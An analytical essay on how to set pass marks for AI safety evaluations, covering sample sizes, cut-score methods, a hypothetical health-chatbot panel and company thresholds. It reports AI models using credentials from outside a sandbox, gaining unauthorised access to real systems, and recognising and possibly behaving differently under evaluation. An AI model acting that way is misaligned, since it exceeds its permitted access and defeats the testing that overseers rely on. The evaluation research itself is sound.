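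Their study also can't show which kind of label works better, because the comparison stage built on the pass/fail stage and both used the same safety verdicts. Mixing the two kinds of label is common. According to *BSO* (2026), a method called SafeDPO uses safety labels to reverse any pair in which the preferred answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. This corrects the judge's mistake, but it can't fix a pair in which both answers are unsafe.

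Developers can't rely on training statistics instead of counting a model's refusals directly. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to use direct preference optimisation to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from helping with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model learned to favour the right answer in almost every training pair, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The average margin reached 1.0 with β at 0.1, which corresponds to the preferred answer becoming about 22,000 times as likely relative to the rejected one. But a refusal that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance could become 22,000 times as likely and still almost never appear.

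A better experiment would label the same answers in three ways: with comparisons, with comparisons that include a reject button, and with criterion-referenced labels. Judges would spend the same amount of time on each. Researchers would train copies of one model on each set of labels, using the same algorithm as far as possible. Independent experts would then check new answers against rules fixed in advance, counting both dangerous answers and wrongful refusals. Reliably distinguishing a model that gives dangerous advice 2% of the time from one that does so 3% of the time would take roughly 3,800 prompts per model, and their win rates might not differ at all.

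## Setting a pass mark for an AI model

After counting a model's dangerous answers, a developer still needs a standard for deciding whether to release it. People use four kinds of standard, which require the model to rank above its rivals, improve on an earlier version, match human professionals, or fail less often than some fixed rate. Ranking has the weakness of any comparison, since the safest of ten models may still be dangerous. The other three standards need more careful interpretation.

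### What recent results leave open

In November 2026 Anthropic tested its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

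That is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 did only slightly better than another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, which had a rate of 3.3%. A tester would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to reliably tell 3.1% from 3.3%. Neither comparison shows whether 3.1% is acceptable. It might be if the scenarios were unusually tempting and other safeguards would have stopped the model, but it would be alarming if an AI agent took someone's password in 3.1% of ordinary jobs.

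The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often an AI agent's work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

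So Fable 5.2 beats both models by a wide margin but still falls short of the professional on nearly 59% of projects. It's hard to say what score would count as parity. If judges compared the work of two equally skilled professionals, each would do at least as well as the other only a little more than half the time, so requiring 100% is probably too strict. The score also doesn't measure how bad the failures were. A client can send back an ugly logo but may not notice a mistake in a set of accounts.

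*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a failure rate. It contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 85.8% when a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

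A conjunctive rule, such as requiring every answer to be right, lowers scores quickly. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports two scores for 615 business questions: the average share of criteria an answer meets, and the share of answers that meet every criterion. If each answer had ten criteria and a model met each one 95% of the time, independently, it would score 95% on the first measure and about 60% on the second.

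Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong in four tries. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the failure rate depend partly on what those five models found hard, so 85.8% isn't the rate at which models handle simple tasks in everyday use. The exam also has no pass mark. A rate of 85.8% might be good enough for sorting holiday photos but much too low for reading medicine labels.

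### Borrowing a pass mark from people

Some researchers take a pass mark from an exam for people. The typical pass mark for exams such as those of the technology company Cisco is about 80%, and *CyberCertBench* (2026), a set of cybersecurity questions, uses this as the minimum competency of a certified professional. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025) treats 70% on one organisation's exams as the level of a minimally qualified human candidate. The paper also uses exams from another organisation, which has no fixed pass mark because it adjusts the mark to the difficulty of each version.

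Often the pass mark isn't public. The CFA Institute, which certifies financial analysts, uses Angoff's method but doesn't disclose the result, so *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?* (2023) relies on outsiders' estimates. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) uses exams from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, which requires 300 points out of 500 but keeps its scoring formula secret. People generally believe that answering any 85% of the questions correctly guarantees a pass. Even if that is true, a model that answers 80% correctly might also pass.

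A published pass mark can still lead to an ambiguous result. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested eight models on essay questions from the Thai bar exam, where the conventional pass mark is 15 out of 30. The paper reports that two of the eight models passed (25%), compared with 15 of 42 students (36%). But it also reports scores of 20, 20 and 16 for the three best models, which would make three passes, or 38%. Whether the models did better or worse than the students therefore depends on the one that scored 16. The pass rate of a group of models isn't very useful anyway, because a law firm would choose a specific model rather than pick one at random.

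A pass mark for humans also depends on what else the profession knows about its candidates. Law students have usually spent years studying, so an examiner can assume that someone who writes a good essay on contracts can also read a date correctly. Humanity's First Exam shows that this assumption is unsafe for models.

### Measuring what a model tends to do

Certification exams mostly test what candidates can do, but a model's safety also depends on its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released materials in October for measuring 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power and ultracrepidarianism (the tendency to give an opinion without the necessary knowledge). Experts wrote a rubric for each propensity, with seven levels from −3 to +3.

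Many of these propensities can be harmful at either extreme. On the cooperativeness scale, a model at −3 refuses almost all joint effort, even when survival is at stake, while a model at +3 cooperates to an equally extreme degree. Each task has a range of levels at which a decision-maker is likely to choose correctly. If six drones must lift a beam together, for example, a drone with an extreme preference for working alone will fail. Researchers can estimate a model's level from its choices, because it should succeed on tasks whose range includes its level and fail on the others.

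"Likely" here means at least 50%, a threshold that plays the same role as the response probability in the Bookmark method. This threshold is lenient for safety, since a model at the edge of a task's range would choose wrongly half the time.

Romero and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 8,376 multiple-choice tasks, each with an intended range. GPT-5.1 then used the rubric to judge each task's range without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of tasks and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Among the propensities with 420 tasks each, exact matches varied from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy.

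A one-level difference could matter a great deal if someone used the scale to set a pass mark. Exact agreement was lowest on tasks designed to tolerate no bias in one direction, where GPT-5.1 tended to judge that they would tolerate some. Romero and colleagues acknowledge they have no ground truth for the right range, so the results show only how consistently two AI models applied the same rubrics. The battery could help a panel describe the behaviour it wants, but the panel would still have to decide which tasks a model must handle and how often it may fail.

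### A cut-score study for a safety evaluation

Suppose the health service that runs the advice line wants a chatbot to answer patients' messages without supervision. The service could adapt the methods that testing professions use to set a pass mark. The rates and panel in this example are invented.

The service first writes a performance standard. When a message describes symptoms that need emergency care, the reply must tell the patient near the start to get that care now, and must not give advice that would delay it. For other messages, the reply must not send the patient to hospital needlessly. Without this last requirement, a chatbot could pass by telling everyone to call 999.

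The service then recruits a panel of 12, including emergency doctors, experienced advisers and patients. The developer's staff can explain how the chatbot works but don't vote. The panel reads real answers from several models without knowing which model wrote them, and sorts the bad ones into classes by severity. It then sets a limit for each class:

| Class | Example | Highest acceptable rate | Messages needed if none fails |
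|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Tells a patient with a possible bleed on the brain to lie down | 1 in 1,000 emergencies | 2,995 |
| Serious | Mentions emergency care only after a page of other advice | 1 in 100 emergencies | 299 |
| Moderate | Gives the right advice but the wrong likely cause | 1 in 20 emergencies | 59 |
| Needless alarm | Sends a patient with a blocked nose to hospital | 1 in 20 other messages | 59 |

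Before the panel votes again, the organisers show it what its proposed limit would mean in practice. If the service receives 100,000 emergency messages a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means that 100 patients would get advice that could kill them. The panel might find this unacceptable and lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, which would allow ten such answers a year but require a test with about 30,000 messages. The panel should also know how often the human advisers make the same mistake.

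The chatbot must meet all four limits, so a low rate of needless alarms can't make up for critical failures. This also makes the test harder for good models to pass. If a good model has a 90% chance of meeting each limit, and the four results are independent, it passes the test only about 66% of the time.

The numbers in the last column come from a short calculation. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is

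(1 − p)^n

For p = 0.001, this chance falls to 5% when n reaches 2,995. If a model has no failures in about 3,000 independent trials, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. For other small rates, the tester needs roughly 3 ÷ p trials.

A test that allows no failures will often reject good models, though. A longer test can allow a few failures and still give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000:

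| Failures allowed | Trials needed (about) | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% | 39% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 99.9% | 57% |

A model that is ten times as safe as required still fails the shortest test about a quarter of the time. A developer who is confident in a model should therefore prefer a longer test.

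The calculation assumes independent trials, which are hard to arrange. Suppose the testers write 100 scenarios and reword each one 30 times. If the model fails on either every version of a scenario or none of them, the 3,000 messages provide only as much evidence as 100. Zero failures would then support a failure rate below about 3%, rather than below 0.1%.

Retesting also makes a pass less reliable. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the shortest test. If the developer submits ten such models in turn, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The service should limit the number of attempts, use new messages each time and count every attempt in its report.

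The marking also has to be very accurate. If an AI judge wrongly flags 1% of good answers, it will report about 30 critical failures in 3,000 messages even if the model made none. Doctors can check those 30, but they also need to check a sample of the answers the judge passed, because a judge that misses dangerous advice would make an unsafe model look safe.

Some failures are too rare for a test of this size to detect reliably. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. If each incident came from one record, the rate is about 1 in 47,000, and a test with 3,000 trials would have only a 6% chance of including one.

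Anthropic later found a fourth incident in records its first search had missed, then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet while Claude's instructions described a simulation. Failures with a shared cause aren't independent, so even a very large test can miss them if it doesn't include the conditions that produce them.

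### Where models differ from human candidates

Many judges in an Angoff study have taught or supervised borderline candidates, but nobody has comparable experience of a barely competent AI model. A model may write a correct proof and then miscount the mugs in a picture, so judges can't easily predict how it will do on one question from how it did on another. Judges would probably do better to assess real answers and set limits on failures, as in the example, than to estimate what a borderline model would get right.

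Test questions also get into training data. A model may learn thousands of published questions along with their answers, a far bigger advantage than a person gets from having seen a few. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research service reviewed about 100 studies of problems with AI tests. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), their paper, lists contaminated data and the gaming of results among the recurring problems. Kelly and colleagues released only about 20% of their prompts, which helps keep the rest out of training data.

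Keeping test questions private doesn't ensure that they are sound. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) flagged items on which weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance would easily explain. Depending on the models used, these made up 48–58% of items in GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and 27–32% in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A flag is only a reason to check an item, since some flags are false alarms and some weaker models may be better at particular subjects. But faulty items can make a pass mark meaningless. If the answer key is wrong on 4% of questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 96%, and one that scores 99% may have learned the key, including its errors.

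Scale is another difference. A human adviser who doesn't recognise the signs of a bleed on the brain endangers only the callers who reach that adviser, and a colleague may notice, whereas every copy of a chatbot will miss the same signs. In a million emergency messages, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 dangerous answers, possibly all to patients who describe their symptoms in the same way. The average rate may hide this, so the panel might also set a limit for each condition. But a developer can correct the error in every copy at once, and a model can take a 3,000-question test, which no human candidate could reasonably do.

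Models may also recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

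Human candidates always know they are taking a test, and learner drivers are probably more careful with an examiner in the car. This does less harm to a test of skill than to a test of propensities. A person can't fake being able to park, but a test of propensities is meant to show what the model will do when nobody is checking. In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it detects signs of a test. If it detected them in 96% of 3,000 trials, only the other 120 would show how it normally behaves, and zero failures in those 120 would support a failure rate below about 2.5%.

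A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently, however, and researchers can measure whether it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, criticizes Anthropic for publishing little about the size or direction of the effect. Anthropic's audit found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. That figure doesn't show whether the choices were safer than they would otherwise have been, which is what matters most for a pass mark.

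### How official rules and companies set the bar

The European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several places. Eriksson and colleagues explain that benchmarks will help regulators decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect society as a whole. The EU's code of practice for such models, published in 2025, asks companies that sign it to set risk acceptance criteria. For each systemic risk, a company defines measurable tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and explains how it decides whether the risk is acceptable, including a safety margin. The company then has to apply those criteria before going ahead with the model.

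This resembles the testing profession's approach, because it requires a reasoned standard without prescribing a number. But each company sets its own criteria, so two companies could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. The code also allows lighter evaluation if a company can show that a new model is at least as safe as one whose risks it has already found acceptable. That saves work, but any mistake in the first verdict carries over to later models, as it does when testers equate exams.

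Company frameworks usually describe thresholds in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

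CB-2 is a performance standard, and someone has to decide what evidence would show that a model meets it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 placed that model below CB-2 partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had several of the same weaknesses. This comparison is reasonable if the earlier verdict on Mythos 5.1 was sound. But a series of modest differences can add up to cross a threshold, so evaluators need to check models against CB-2 itself from time to time.

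Anthropic also asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development. This threshold is numerical but relative to an earlier pace. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more. Outsiders can judge those reasons more easily if the company reports whether its current models would have passed under the old wording.

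Outside review could help here, as an observer does at a standard-setting workshop. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed part of the August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Such a review can test a report's reasoning but can't establish whether the underlying evidence is complete.

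Some frameworks let developers change their requirements in response to competitors' conduct. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic's 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a similar provision, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small.

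Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. They agreed to have internal and outside experts test their models before release and to share information about managing risks, but the commitments set no limit on how often a model could fail and still be released.

### Fixed bars or added risk

The argument for a fixed bar is that people experience the total risk, however small each company's share of it. If each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the last, the risk after ten releases could be 2.6 times its starting level, even though every model passed. Clauses about competitors can have a similar effect. If one company lowers its safeguards, each of the others can argue that lowering its own would add little risk, and the safeguards that justified the original bar may disappear without anyone deciding that the result is acceptable.

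A fixed bar also lets a company commit to a decision before seeing the results. Once it has spent heavily on a model and announced a launch date, it has a strong reason to decide that a 3.1% failure rate is good enough. If the company published its limit in advance, anyone can check the result against it.

Supporters of measuring added risk reply that people already have alternatives and face risks before a model is released. Suppose human advisers miss 1 in 100 emergencies and a chatbot misses 1 in 500. If the health service insists on a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and keeps the human advisers, 1,000 patients in every 100,000 emergencies will get bad advice instead of 200. Withholding a model also prevents little misuse if people can download an equally capable one. Added risk may also be easier to estimate, since researchers can test people with and without the new model, whereas nobody can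 directly measure the total risk of a new biological weapon. Company reports already use this kind of reasoning. The contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, describes the alignment risk update "as a Delta", meaning a change from an earlier assessment.

The chatbot example is a strong argument against setting a fixed bar without looking at the alternatives. But the result depends heavily on which alternative the developer compares the chatbot with. It saves lives compared with human advisers, but may lead to more deaths than human advisers who use it as a second opinion. Total harm also depends on the number of users as well as the failure rate. If the chatbot is so convenient that ten times as many people rely on it, it could give 2,000 dangerous answers instead of 200, and whether that is better or worse depends on what the extra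 users would otherwise have done.

The panel can avoid much of the conflict by using information about alternatives when it sets the pass mark, then applying that mark without adjusting it to the model under test. Testing specialists already do this by showing judges how real candidates performed before the final vote. The health service's panel might accept a miss rate of 1 in 500 because the human advisers do worse, write down that reason, and agree to review the pass mark after a year. A chatbot that misses 1 in 300 would then fail, even if it was the best on the market and twice as safe as the previous version.
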